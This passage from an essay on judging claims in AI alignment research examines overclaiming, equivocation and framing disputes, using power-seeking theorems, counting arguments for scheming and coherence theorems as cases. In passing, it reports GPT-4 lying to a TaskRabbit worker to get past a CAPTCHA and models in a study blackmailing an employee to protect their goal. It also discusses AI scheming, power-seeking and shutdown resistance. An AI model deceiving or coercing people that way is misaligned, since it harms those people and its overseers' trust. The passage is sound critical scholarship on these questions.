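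The paper's title is broader than its theorems and holds only under the conditions they state. An appendix describes an agent that can take a road to three final states or a quicker road to two of them. The first road gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best choice only a third of the time, because the quicker road usually leads to the best of the three states too.

Readers mostly want to know whether the AI systems that companies train will seek power over people. That conclusion needs several premises that the theorems do not supply, and the authors commented on four of them:

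| Premise | What Turner and colleagues wrote about it |
|---|---|
| Trained systems act like optimal policies | They rarely do, but the authors expected the main conclusions to generalize |
| The agent can observe the full state of the world | In most real tasks it cannot |
| The reward function that designers choose resembles a typical arrangement | Designers try to choose good ones, but may find it hard to avoid those that encourage harmful power-seeking |
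| An agent that gains power in the formal sense takes it away from others | Nobody yet understands formally when this happens |

They also stated that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. The paper does fairly well under the three-step procedure because they labelled most of the gap between theorem and conclusion as expectation or conjecture. Citing the paper as proof that AI systems will seek power is an overclaim. Before a conference had accepted the paper, one reader warned against citing it as a formal proof of a core argument of the field.

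Turner later became much more critical of the work. In an early discussion, the researcher Richard Ngo had objected that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, so we could learn little from it about agents that people can build. Turner compared the theory to the spherical cow of the physicist's joke, a simple model to which one then adds the differences that matter. Ngo answered that studying some simple models leaves people understanding less than before. Turner eventually wrote in a note on the exchange that Ngo had been right.

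In May 2023 Turner added a notice to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about the theorems, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". The main reason is a premise missing from the table, that a trained system pursues its reward. In the theorems, the agent maximizes reward by definition. Turner came to think that in modern training, reward mostly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and that what the trained system aims at is a separate question. The careful list of caveats had omitted the one its lead author later considered most important. The third step of the procedure has the same weakness, because readers can list only the premises they notice.

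We can sometimes test a premise on a case with a known answer. Anyone who concludes from the theorems that AI systems will probably seek power must assume that what holds for most reward functions will probably hold for the system that training produces. In a later essay against a similar argument, Turner jokingly called two of his own papers irrelevant counting arguments and reproduced an example about a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that give the right answers to those 992 problems fail on most of the others, so counting functions would lead us to expect the network to fail too. Yet such networks learn to solve new problems, because training favours some functions over others, which a simple count ignores.

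Even a theorem about trained systems would leave part of the claim unsupported. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separated three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. An argument that power is useful therefore does not show that agents will pursue it, still less that they will permanently disempower humanity.

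Critics also need to apply the procedure to their own evidence. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no. This illustrates Thorstad's point that language models understand more than the literal goal they receive. But to conclude that such a system would behave well, one would also have to assume that it would do what it says. Thorstad's main conclusion is safer because it is only that the leading arguments have not established the catastrophic claim.

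*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to instrumental convergence, and also states the limits of its claims. It notes that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, in which case instrumental convergence doesn't help predict what the agent will do. Instrumental convergence becomes more useful for prediction if agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The paper says at the outset that it does not defend the whole argument for catastrophic risk.

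### Evidence that AI systems scheme

Claims can go beyond experimental results as well as theorems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares 1970s research on whether apes could learn human language with research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. The paper argues that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that scheming research risks repeating these mistakes.

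Summerfield and colleagues discuss a well-known story about GPT-4 from the report that OpenAI published with the model. GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), and pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that people who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the site for the model, which couldn't do so itself. The story shows that the model could produce a useful lie, but it gives no reason to think that the model would have come up with the plan alone, which is what most people would want to know about scheming.

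The critics also complained that many studies lack a control condition, a comparison case without the feature that is supposed to cause the behaviour. Language models are partly random and respond to quirks in their instructions, so one that sometimes behaves badly may not be pursuing any hidden goal. In one study the critics discussed, models could protect their assigned goal by blackmailing an employee who was having an affair. The researchers had put the models under strong pressure and closed off other ways of achieving the goal. The critics thought the study showed that models can behave this way but revealed little about how often they would in real use.

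Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had worked on the blackmail study and several of the other criticized papers, welcomed the critique and accepted much of it. He added that the need for controls depends on the question:

| Question | What one example can show | How much controls matter |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a model to do this? | Almost nothing | They are essential |
| Could a model do this if it tried? | A lot, if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be chance | They are important, but not always essential |
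| Does safety training always prevent this? | That it does not | Less |

Hubinger put the blackmail study in the last row. The critics had written that its authors "admit" in supplementary material how artificial the scenario was. Hubinger objected because he thought the study had made this prominent throughout. If he is right, the study's conclusion, that safety training can fail in an extreme case, does not go beyond its evidence. Someone who cites it to show that models blackmail people in ordinary use overclaims. The two sides were partly discussing different conclusions, which is why the second step of the procedure requires the author's own words.

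Hubinger also doubted that researchers are always to blame when journalists exaggerate. He guessed that the CAPTCHA story drew more attention than its writers had expected. That seems a fair defence of the original report, but not of researchers who later repeated the story without its details.

The sharpest disagreement was about language. Summerfield and colleagues thought the findings often did not justify words such as "willing", which suggest that a model has beliefs and desires. Hubinger replied that models play characters that can have beliefs and desires, and that the safety of the usual assistant character matters a great deal. Better controls would not settle this, because both sides could accept every observation and still disagree about how to describe it.

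The complaint about controls does not depend on the comparison with apes, which is open to question. Hubinger remarked that the early ape research may have been more on the right track than its critics allow. But even if every claim about the apes had been correct, a study without a control condition would still provide very little evidence about how likely AI systems are to scheme.

### Is it an error if every theorem is correct?

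A reviewer checking only for broken proofs and wrong numbers would not have flagged "basically proven", a citation of the power theorems as proof of catastrophe, or the shortened CAPTCHA story. Whether these count as errors depends partly on what the author asserted.

"Basically proven" was a false claim about the state of the evidence. Anyone who can read the theorem can confirm that it does not address dimension, so this overclaim is also a checkable error. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that they expected their conclusions to generalize. A critic can call that expectation unreasonable but cannot refute it by pointing to the theorem. Many overclaims fall between these two cases, for instance when reviewers disagree about whether the evidence supports the word "likely".

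The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, published its acceptance criteria in September 2026. Its correctness criterion requires an article's claims to be "worthy of belief". Proofs and calculations must be right, arguments must be sound, and authors must make caveats as prominent as they are serious, in the abstract if necessary. By this standard, an article can fail on correctness even if all its theorems are true. The Journal also asks reviewers to warn readers, in an abstract of their own, when the authors have not shared code or data.

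I would expect editors to disagree about how prominent a caveat needs to be.

 

Turner and colleagues say in their paper's discussion and conclusion, but not in its abstract, that learned policies are rarely optimal. The abstract does specify optimal policies in MDPs, which is enough to alert a specialist but probably not a government adviser. They could not have included the caveat about reward, because they had not yet thought of it. A reviewer could reasonably say both that they disclosed every weakness they knew of and that the step from their theorems to real systems was not credible.

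An author can avoid overclaiming by being vague. If Wentworth had written only that his theorem "sheds light on" information at a distance, nobody could have shown that he went too far, but readers would have learned less. The Journal addresses this by asking that a conceptual argument be "precise enough to be wrong". It also declines, without review, papers that report findings about a model's internals but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Authors must therefore state the conclusion they want readers to draw, and reviewers can compare it with the result.

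### Claiming too little

If reviewers penalize only claims that are too strong, authors have a reason to make claims that are too weak. Samuel Bowman argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that researchers who study language technology had overcorrected for hype by making misleading or false statements about what the best systems could not do, for example by citing the failures of older systems as if newer ones shared them. Bowman thought this damaged the field's credibility, made it harder to deal with the harms of existing systems, and left people less prepared for much more capable ones.

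The three steps also work for underclaims. Suppose a paper reports that a system failed a test several years ago and concludes that language models cannot do the task. The missing premise is that newer models are no better, which a researcher can often test in an afternoon.

Caution also takes time. Responding to the complaint that his work was too informal, Wentworth argued that academic incentives push people to put defensibility ahead of finding the truth, for instance by adding formal detail that doesn't fit the problem. Jenner agreed that this happens and admitted doing things in past papers only to make them defensible. But Jenner thought more precision would have helped Wentworth reach true results faster. Overclaims can waste time too. Turner wrote that thousands of hours spent proving theorems about power were misdirected, and blamed the idea that trained systems seek reward.

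Turner's notice about those theorems could itself lead a reader to underclaim. It applies to one post, and it also points to later work that dropped some of the assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal and requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that a change in its goal or some other setting can redirect it to different outcomes. An agent that picks the best of a few random plans is far from optimal, but changing which state it values can still redirect it from shutdown to B or C. At least as many goals then lead it elsewhere as lead it to accept shutdown.

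This removes one premise, but inferring what a particular trained system will do from what most goals would lead an agent to do is still a large step. Neither the later paper nor Turner's notice therefore shows whether AI systems will seek power. Similarly, a handful of anecdotes cannot show whether models scheme often or rarely.

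## When does an argument fail because a word changes meaning?

An overclaim leaves a gap between the evidence and the conclusion, which a reader can find by comparing the two. Equivocation leaves a gap too, but a repeated word makes it easy to overlook. The invented argument about honesty contains an example:

1. Our trained model is honest.
2. An honest model hides nothing from its overseers.
3. So our trained model hides nothing from its overseers.

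The conclusion follows if "honest" has one meaning throughout, but the first and second premises are believable under different meanings of the word.

### The substitution test

A critic can test for this by replacing the suspect word with two separate terms and rechecking each premise. For example, "honest" could become honest₁, meaning "answers questions truthfully", and honest₂, meaning "conceals nothing".

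| Reading | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest₁ in both | Roughly true of the 200 test questions | False, since a truthful model can keep quiet about a plan | Yes |
| honest₂ in both | Unsupported, since nobody tested for concealment | True by definition | Yes |
| honest₁ in the first, honest₂ in the second | Roughly true | True by definition | No |

An argument equivocates when its premises are all true only if a word changes meaning between them, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow.

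Using a word in two senses doesn't harm an argument if no step depends on the senses being the same. If a step does, the author can make the argument valid by adding a premise that connects them, such as "a model that answers questions truthfully conceals nothing". That premise needs evidence, which researchers could gather by giving a model a secret and checking whether it reveals the secret without being asked.

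### Barring the disputed word

Two people can also each use a word consistently but mean different things by it. *Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers 2011) offers a method for detecting and resolving such disagreements. Its opening example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, always facing him. People who agree on all these movements can still disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel, but only over what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its side, then behind it.

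The method has three steps:

1. Stop using the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word on which the two sides still disagree, and whose truth matters to the original dispute.
3. If there is one, argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was probably only about the word.

Suppose two reviewers argue about whether the model in the invented example "lied" when it gave its 12 false answers. If they stop using the word, they may find they agree that the answers were false and that the model had no better information. Then they disagree only about whether an honest mistake counts as a lie. But if one reviewer thinks the model had the right answers and withheld them, they disagree about the model, and an experiment might help settle it.

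Chalmers recommends handling questions of the form "What is X?" by replacing X with two numbered terms, one for each side's definition. If one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices, they can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. Many disputes are only partly verbal, so the two may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, but that question is clearer than the one they started with.

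Chalmers does not claim that the method is mechanical. A dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and substantive between another. A few words may also be so basic that nobody can state the disagreement without them. If a language had only one moral word, "good", barring it could leave people unable to express a real moral disagreement. Sometimes the word itself matters, as when a court has to decide what counts as murder.

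People can also appear to agree because they use the same words to mean different things. Dale and Saad make this point in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* about technical proposals that assume AI systems should be aligned with "human preferences" or "human values". These phrases are flexible enough to account for some of the apparent agreement.

Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right response is to declare it over. Anyone who wrongly calls a dispute merely verbal therefore ends a disagreement that people still needed to resolve.

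### Did GPT-4 solve a problem that researchers had called hard?

In an old parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), you wish for your mother to be away from the centre of a burning building, and a device grants the wish by throwing her out of the building. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Some people concluded that MIRI's researchers had been wrong about how hard it is to make an AI understand human values, and therefore about how hard alignment is.

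Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, rejected that version. He agreed that MIRI had never thought the problem was getting an AI merely to understand human values. His argument concerned what MIRI had called value identification or value specification, which he quoted as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from non-valuable outcomes". Three abilities need separate names here:

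| Ability | What it means | Did Barnett think GPT-4 showed it? | Had MIRI thought it a hard part of alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The system knows what people value | Yes | No, according to both sides |
| Specifying | People have an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would | Nearly | Yes according to Barnett, no according to Bensinger |
| Caring | The system itself pursues what people value | He did not claim so | Yes, according to both sides |

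Specifying human values differs from understanding them because a system that understands them might lie about them or say nothing. Barnett thought people could soon ask a model how good an outcome was and use its answers.

In the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that putting values into an AI's preferences differs from putting them into its predictions, and that MIRI "is always in every instance talking about the first thing". He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would leave the main problem unsolved. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky was refuting a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, thought Barnett had misunderstood his past arguments. Soares added that he had not chosen the name "value learning" and might have applied it to a problem it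 was not meant for.

For the substitution test, Barnett's argument can be put like this:

1. MIRI's researchers said that specifying human values was a hard and important part of alignment.
2. GPT-4 goes a long way towards specifying human values.
3. So they should think alignment is easier than they used to.

Specify₁ is the middle row of the table, and specify₂ is getting human values into a system's own goals, accurately enough that a very powerful system could safely pursue them. If the argument uses specify₂ throughout, its first premise is true, but Barnett did not assert the second. The argument also avoids equivocation if it uses specify₁ throughout, and the second premise is then plausible, but MIRI's researchers denied the first. Their colleague Rob Bensinger had wondered whether "pinpointing" outcomes meant doing so in the agent's beliefs or in its goals. When Barnett explained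 that he meant an explicit function that people could consult, Bensinger called this a "helpful clarification", but did not think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem.

Under this test, the charge of equivocation therefore depends on what several people meant years earlier. Barnett had evidence for his reading. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because its instructions omit most of what Mickey cares about. Soares also said that "the critical work is mostly in designing an effective value learning process" and in connecting the result properly to the system that pursues it. This looks like two tasks, and the first is close to specify₁. An article on Arbital, a website that hosted much of MIRI's writing, described a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and outputs what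 people truly value. According to the article, such a function would probably solve the whole problem.

But the Arbital function returns human values "in all its glory", whereas Barnett asked only for the judgement of an ordinary person. "Human values" may therefore also have two senses: what people say when asked, and what they would endorse after much more knowledge and reflection. Soares said that the hard part was finding concepts that would still be worth pursuing when a superintelligence optimized for them. He didn't think ordinary people could find such concepts directly, so a model that matched their moral answers would not have found them either.

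### What remains of the dispute

If everyone stopped using "specify" and "value identification", they would still disagree about whether a reliable judge of outcomes makes alignment much easier. Barnett thought such a judge would help because developers could use it to train other systems, though they would still have to ensure that those systems adopted the intended goals. One critic replied that a short program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this solves alignment. Others answered that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a model could be part of the system it was guiding.

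Bensinger argued that caring might remain hard even if understanding is easy, because a system with false beliefs makes bad predictions and gets corrected, while a system with bad goals can still predict well. A commenter objected that training can penalize bad behaviour just as it penalizes bad predictions. Bensinger answered that a system with an unrelated goal could behave well in training because it expected this to serve that goal, and would then receive the same reward as a system that cared. This disagreement is about how AI systems learn and does not depend on what "specify" means.

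Barnett tried to make part of the dispute testable by asking Soares for something people could do but models would not be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares first doubted that the request would still be relevant once they had cleared up the misunderstanding. He later predicted that upcoming models trained only on data up to 1990 would not independently invent certain indirect ways of telling a superintelligence what to pursue. Because he said this was only tangentially a test of the ability he cared about, a correct prediction would have settled little of the dispute.

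Neither side accepted that it had equivocated. Soares apologized for making Barnett repeat the distinction between understanding and specifying, but said that he still only partly understood the argument. A year later, Barnett wrote that he had been "too careless with my language" but had not changed his mind about the content. He was admitting that he had written unclearly. Equivocation is a different fault because it makes an argument invalid, while an unclear argument may be valid once readers work out what it is.

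### More of what?

In the second dispute, the word that may change meaning is "more". *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of the argument. We draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect Ys, we will probably get an X. In this dispute, the Xs are schemers and the Ys are systems that do not scheme.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked this version, which they took from an earlier report by Carlsmith. It begins from the premise that schemers can have "a wide variety of goals", since almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to behave well until it gains power. The motives of a system that does not scheme have to be more specific. The argument can be written as follows:

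1. There are more ways to be a schemer than not to be one.
2. If there are more ways to get one result than another, the first result is more likely.
3. So training is more likely to produce a schemer.

"More" can mean "a greater number" or "a greater share of the probability". If it means a greater number, the first premise is plausible, but the second is not true in general. A fair lottery has more losing tickets than winning ones, but this makes losing likely only because every ticket has the same chance. If "more" means a greater share of the probability, the second premise is trivially true, but the first just restates the conclusion.

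Even more₁ is unclear until somebody says what to count. Suppose a small network has 1,000 possible settings that all do perfectly in training. Of these, 900 produce the same honest behavior, and the other 100 produce ten different kinds of scheming, with ten settings for each. Honest settings then outnumber scheming ones nine to one, but there are ten kinds of scheming and only one kind of honest behavior.

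| What we measure | Honest | Scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds of behaviour | 1 of 11, or 9% | 10 of 11, or 91% |
| Number of settings | 900 of 1,000, or 90% | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Probability after training, if training is 18 times as likely to reach any given scheming setting as any given honest one | 33% | 67% |

The first two rows are both correct counts, but they suggest opposite conclusions. Only the third row answers the question people care about, and it requires a fact about training (invented here) that counting cannot provide. Mathematicians call a rule for weighting possibilities a measure. An argument that moves from a count to a probability without defending a measure relies on the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them.

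Belrose and Pope objected to this principle and compared the argument with a similar one about overfitting, where a network fits its training data but fails on new cases. By the same reasoning, networks should nearly always overfit badly, but they rarely do, as with the network that learned to add. The comparison is a counterexample to the form of the argument, as the two small graphs were to the theorem about graph networks. It shows that a result isn't likely just because most of the possibilities lead to it, but not that schemers are unlikely, since training might favour them for other reasons.

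One reader objected that engineers had worked hard to prevent overfitting, so its rarity today does not show that people were wrong to expect it at first. Nobody yet knows equivalent techniques against scheming. This objection uses the qualification in the general form, "without a strong reason to expect Ys". It is a reasonable request for evidence about which systems training favours, but it gives no measure under which schemers outweigh other systems.

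Another commenter separated a strict version of the argument from a hazy one. The strict version treats all possible goals as equally likely, and the commenter agreed with Belrose and Pope that this made it very weak. The hazy version claims only that scheming deserves serious weight because there seem to be many ways for it to arise. The commenter thought this version was stronger but still only weak evidence, whereas Belrose and Pope's title claims "no evidence". Carlsmith welcomed the challenge and thought the theoretical arguments about scheming needed much more scrutiny.

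Critics and some sympathetic readers therefore agreed that the strict version fails, but they did not call the fault equivocation. Belrose and Pope accused its defenders of relying on a bad principle. On the analysis above, the same fault can be either a change in the meaning of "more" or a false second premise, depending on which reading the author intended.

The test also leaves open a disagreement about "goal", because substituting terms can't settle how to describe AI systems. Belrose and Pope doubted that these systems have inner goals separate from how they behave. If they are right, it is unclear what the argument was counting.

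### Logic that anyone can check, and meanings that people dispute

Once a critic has fixed the meaning of every word in an argument, any competent person can check whether the conclusion follows, just as they could check a step in a proof. But a charge of equivocation also includes a claim about what the author meant. The evidence for that claim is the surrounding text, the author's other writing and the author's own explanation.

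During the dispute about MIRI, Barnett cited a 2010 exchange in which someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied "Well said." Barnett took this as some evidence that Yudkowsky had expected machines to understand language very late and had considered this a major part of the problem. Bensinger answered that a prediction about when machines would understand language is not evidence of whether this was a major part of alignment. Another reader pointed out that the remark came from a comparison with chess programs, which had taken only a few decades to go from playing legal moves to beating grandmasters. In that context, the remark looks like a forecast about speed, and Barnett's use of it seems weak.

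An author's later account of what a text meant does not always settle the matter either. One reviewer of Barnett's post argued that someone who read Yudkowsky's old essays recently may know what they contain better than someone who remembers them from 2008. Authors forget, and may remember their earlier views as closer to their present ones than they were. But they also know about intentions they didn't write down. A reviewer judging whether a text contains an error should usually give more weight to its most natural reading, though private intentions also matter to a historian asking what the author believed.

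Critics can avoid some of these difficulties by naming the word, both senses and the step that depends on the change. *Dreams of AI alignment* makes a much broader charge, that a lot of the case for accident risk from AI comes down to "a set of subtle word games". A commenter replied that people broadly agree that suggestive terms are bad, but that this is a much weaker claim than the essay's. The substitution test applies only to a specific argument, so readers can't use it to check a charge about "a lot of the case". Some arguments about loaded terms also don't involve equivocation. The dispute over what coherence theorems show about rational agents, for example, is largely about which framing to accept.

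### How much should a reader repair?

Philosophers often recommend reading an argument charitably, in its strongest form, because a critic who refutes a weak reading may have refuted something nobody believes. Barnett suspected that Yudkowsky was answering a "stock character", a composite of everyone who had made the cruder argument to him before. With a more charitable reading, they would have sooner reached the question of whether an explicit judge of values is useful. Misreadings like this are common, and differing interpretations appear to cause most of the disagreement when people rate such arguments.

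The drawback is that a sufficiently generous reader can repair any argument. If a step doesn't follow, the reader can make it valid by adding the premise "if the earlier claims are true, so is this one". More often, the added premise sounds reasonable. Someone who already believes that training makes models open may read "honest" as "conceals nothing" and assume that the 200 questions tested for concealment. A hostile reader will choose the senses that make the argument fail. Both readers may apply the test correctly, but only one will report an error.

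*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offered an extended metaphor without clearly laying out their premises, which made it difficult to write a reply. When authors leave their premises unclear, a critic has to construct the argument before attacking it, and the authors can always answer that they meant something else. This is a reason to want conceptual arguments that are, in the Alignment Journal's phrase, precise enough to be wrong.

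A reviewer can be charitable without hiding the flaw by recording the flaw in the original text, then the repair, and then any premise the repair adds. Barnett's later restatement shows why reviewers should judge the original and the repaired version separately. In it, he drops the phrase "value identification" and claims that many people around 2015 expected an AI to follow a flawed goal rigidly and literally, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. This is much easier to understand, and readers can check the second half by using a model. But it is about many people on LessWrong, while the original was about three researchers at MIRI, and Barnett noted that the two were not identical. If the restatement is right, the original could still be wrong about what those three meant.

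## When is a disagreement about framing and not about error?

Two people can agree on the meaning of every word in an argument and on every step, and still disagree about whether the argument is any good. The invented argument about honesty, for example, ended with a definition of alignment that a reader could reject without being able to show that it was false.

People can reject a framing without finding a wrong step in a proof. Some deny that the concepts fit, as Summerfield and colleagues did when they objected to calling a language model "willing". Some find an assumption unreasonable, as Ngo did with the assumption of optimal policies in Turner's theorems about power. Others accept the concepts and the mathematics but think the answer doesn't matter, which was roughly Turner's later view of the same theorems.

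### What does a counterexample refute?

Disagreements of this kind occur even in mathematics, where a counterexample does not always end the discussion. The philosopher Imre Lakatos showed how in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a dialogue between a teacher and a class about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. They discuss Leonhard Euler's formula, corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

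The teacher offers a proof, which works like this for the cube:

1. Remove one face and stretch the rest of the surface flat. This leaves 8 corners, 12 edges and 5 faces, so the total should now be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged. There are now 8 corners, 17 edges and 10 triangles.
3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Each time, either one edge and one face disappear, or one corner, two edges and one face do. The total stays the same until a single triangle is left, with 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, which gives 1.

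One student objects that if you take a triangle from the middle of the flat figure, only a face disappears, so the total changes. This is a counterexample to step 3, but the formula is still true of the cube. The teacher can repair the proof by taking triangles from the outside, in a suitable order.

Another student describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Everyone accepts the arithmetic, but they can disagree about what it counts against:

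| What people blame | What they do about it | What happens to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem | Restrict it to convex solids, which have no dents or holes | It holds, but for far fewer solids |
| The definition | Define a polyhedron as a single connected surface, so that the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other | It holds for both of them |
| A step in the proof | Notice that the hollow cube cannot be stretched flat after losing a face, and make this a condition of the theorem | It no longer covers the hollow cube |

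Each of these deals with the hollow cube, and the choice between them depends partly on what we want the word "polyhedron" for, but they are not equally good. Lakatos called the habit of redefining a word to exclude awkward cases "monster-barring". A square picture frame with 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces gives a total of 0. Its surface is connected, so anyone who blamed the definition has to change it again. The condition taken from the proof already excludes the frame, though solids with ring-shaped faces later require another condition. In alignment theory, Lorell similarly saved a version of the natural latents theorem by changing the measure of error.

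### "There are no coherence theorems"

A dispute about AI and rational choice raises the same question of what to blame. In expected utility theory, each outcome has a score, called its utility, and an option's value is the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. An option with an even chance of scoring 10 or 0 has a value of 5. An agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if there is some set of scores and probabilities under which every option it chooses has the highest value available.

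Many alignment researchers expected advanced AI to be like this. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, described a line of thought on which advanced AI will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, because of what people call coherence arguments. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, put the argument in three lines:

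1. There are theorems which state that, unless an agent is representable as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So they will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Authors often argued from the third line that such agents would seek power and resist being shut down.

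Thornley's charge was that the first line is false, and that people could have discovered this by looking up the theorems they cited.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent is representable as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other axioms (Savage also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences) | Any mention of dominated strategies |
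| Dutch book results | Someone can offer an agent bets that guarantee a loss exactly when its degrees of belief, or its way of updating them, break certain rules | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any mention of preferences or dominated strategies |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule out no circumstances | A reason to think that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

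The complete class theorem comes closest, so its assumption of completeness matters a lot. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. You might prefer neither, and still prefer neither if the egg came with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap has incomplete preferences and can't be represented as maximizing expected utility.

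The usual argument against gaps is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. You have the egg, and someone offers you the album for it. You have no preference, so you might agree. They then offer the egg back for the album and a dollar. You have no preference here either, so you might agree again and end up with the egg and one dollar less.

Thornley answers with the rule that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. You turned down the egg, so you keep the album rather than pay a dollar to get the egg back. The rule protects an agent from every money pump of this kind. Thornley also proved that it never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier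 ones. If that is right, the first line of the argument is false, because some agents that do not maximize expected utility can reliably avoid dominated strategies.

### How defenders replied

Some of the replies to *There are no coherence theorems* were about its title. Habryka wrote that the cited theorems are obviously real and obviously relevant to coherence. By the title's reasoning, one could say there are no voting impossibility theorems because Arrow's theorem has assumptions that do not always hold. Rohin Shah offered a small theorem of his own about an agent that puts a price on switching between any two possible worlds. If nobody can pump money out of the agent, and it would pay to move from world A to world B and from B to C, then it would not move from C back to A for free.

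Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but denied that it was a coherence theorem in the relevant sense, because it shows only that the agent's preferences contain no cycles. In Lakatos's terms this looks like monster-barring. But Thornley also told Habryka that he could reserve the term "coherence theorems" for whatever he liked, because the first line of the argument is false even without the word "coherence". Removing the disputed word is the test Chalmers recommends for verbal disputes, and here it shows that the dispute over the title was largely verbal but the one over the first line was not.

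Other replies were about completeness. Habryka found it quite reasonable, and asked for a concrete case where a powerful and useful system would lack it. Jan Kulveit called it "actually crazy", because every bit of thinking uses resources and real agents can't compare everything with everything. Habryka agreed that no real agent has complete preferences, and added that none is perfectly Bayesian either. They therefore agreed that completeness is an idealization, which leaves open whether it is useful. Similarly, physicists ignore friction in some problems but not in others, and nobody can prove from the equations alone which problems those are.

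The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, objected to Thornley's rule. The original egg is no longer on offer when the second trade comes, so he saw no reason for the agent to care that it once was. Thornley was prepared to grant this as a claim about what rationality requires. But the alignment argument is about what advanced systems will do, and they might follow the rule whether or not they have a reason to. Gustafsson asked why artificial agents would be less likely than others to ignore the past. Thornley replied that most humans don't ignore it, and that artificial agents could have better memories of what they turned down.

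There was also disagreement about what a preference is. In another copy of the discussion under *There are no coherence theorems*, a commenter argued that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, and that an agent that sticks to its past decisions will behave as if it had complete preferences, whatever goes on inside it. Thornley answered that this happens only after the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which may take a very long time or never happen. We also can't predict anything from behaviour until we say what the preferences are about. Someone who pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if they care only about flavours, but not if they enjoy the sequence of trades.

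Yudkowsky replied that he cared whether agents pursue dominated strategies, not whether they can be represented in a certain way. He wanted an example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but doesn't pursue dominated strategies, with its actual choices specified. Thornley described an agent with three options and a gap in its preferences, but nobody could point to a real advanced system of that kind. Another commenter thought Thornley's agent was only slightly different from one that maximizes expected utility, so the theorems still point to something real. Thornley answered that agents can have arbitrarily many gaps and may then behave quite differently from an expected utility maximizer.

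### One sentence, three classifications

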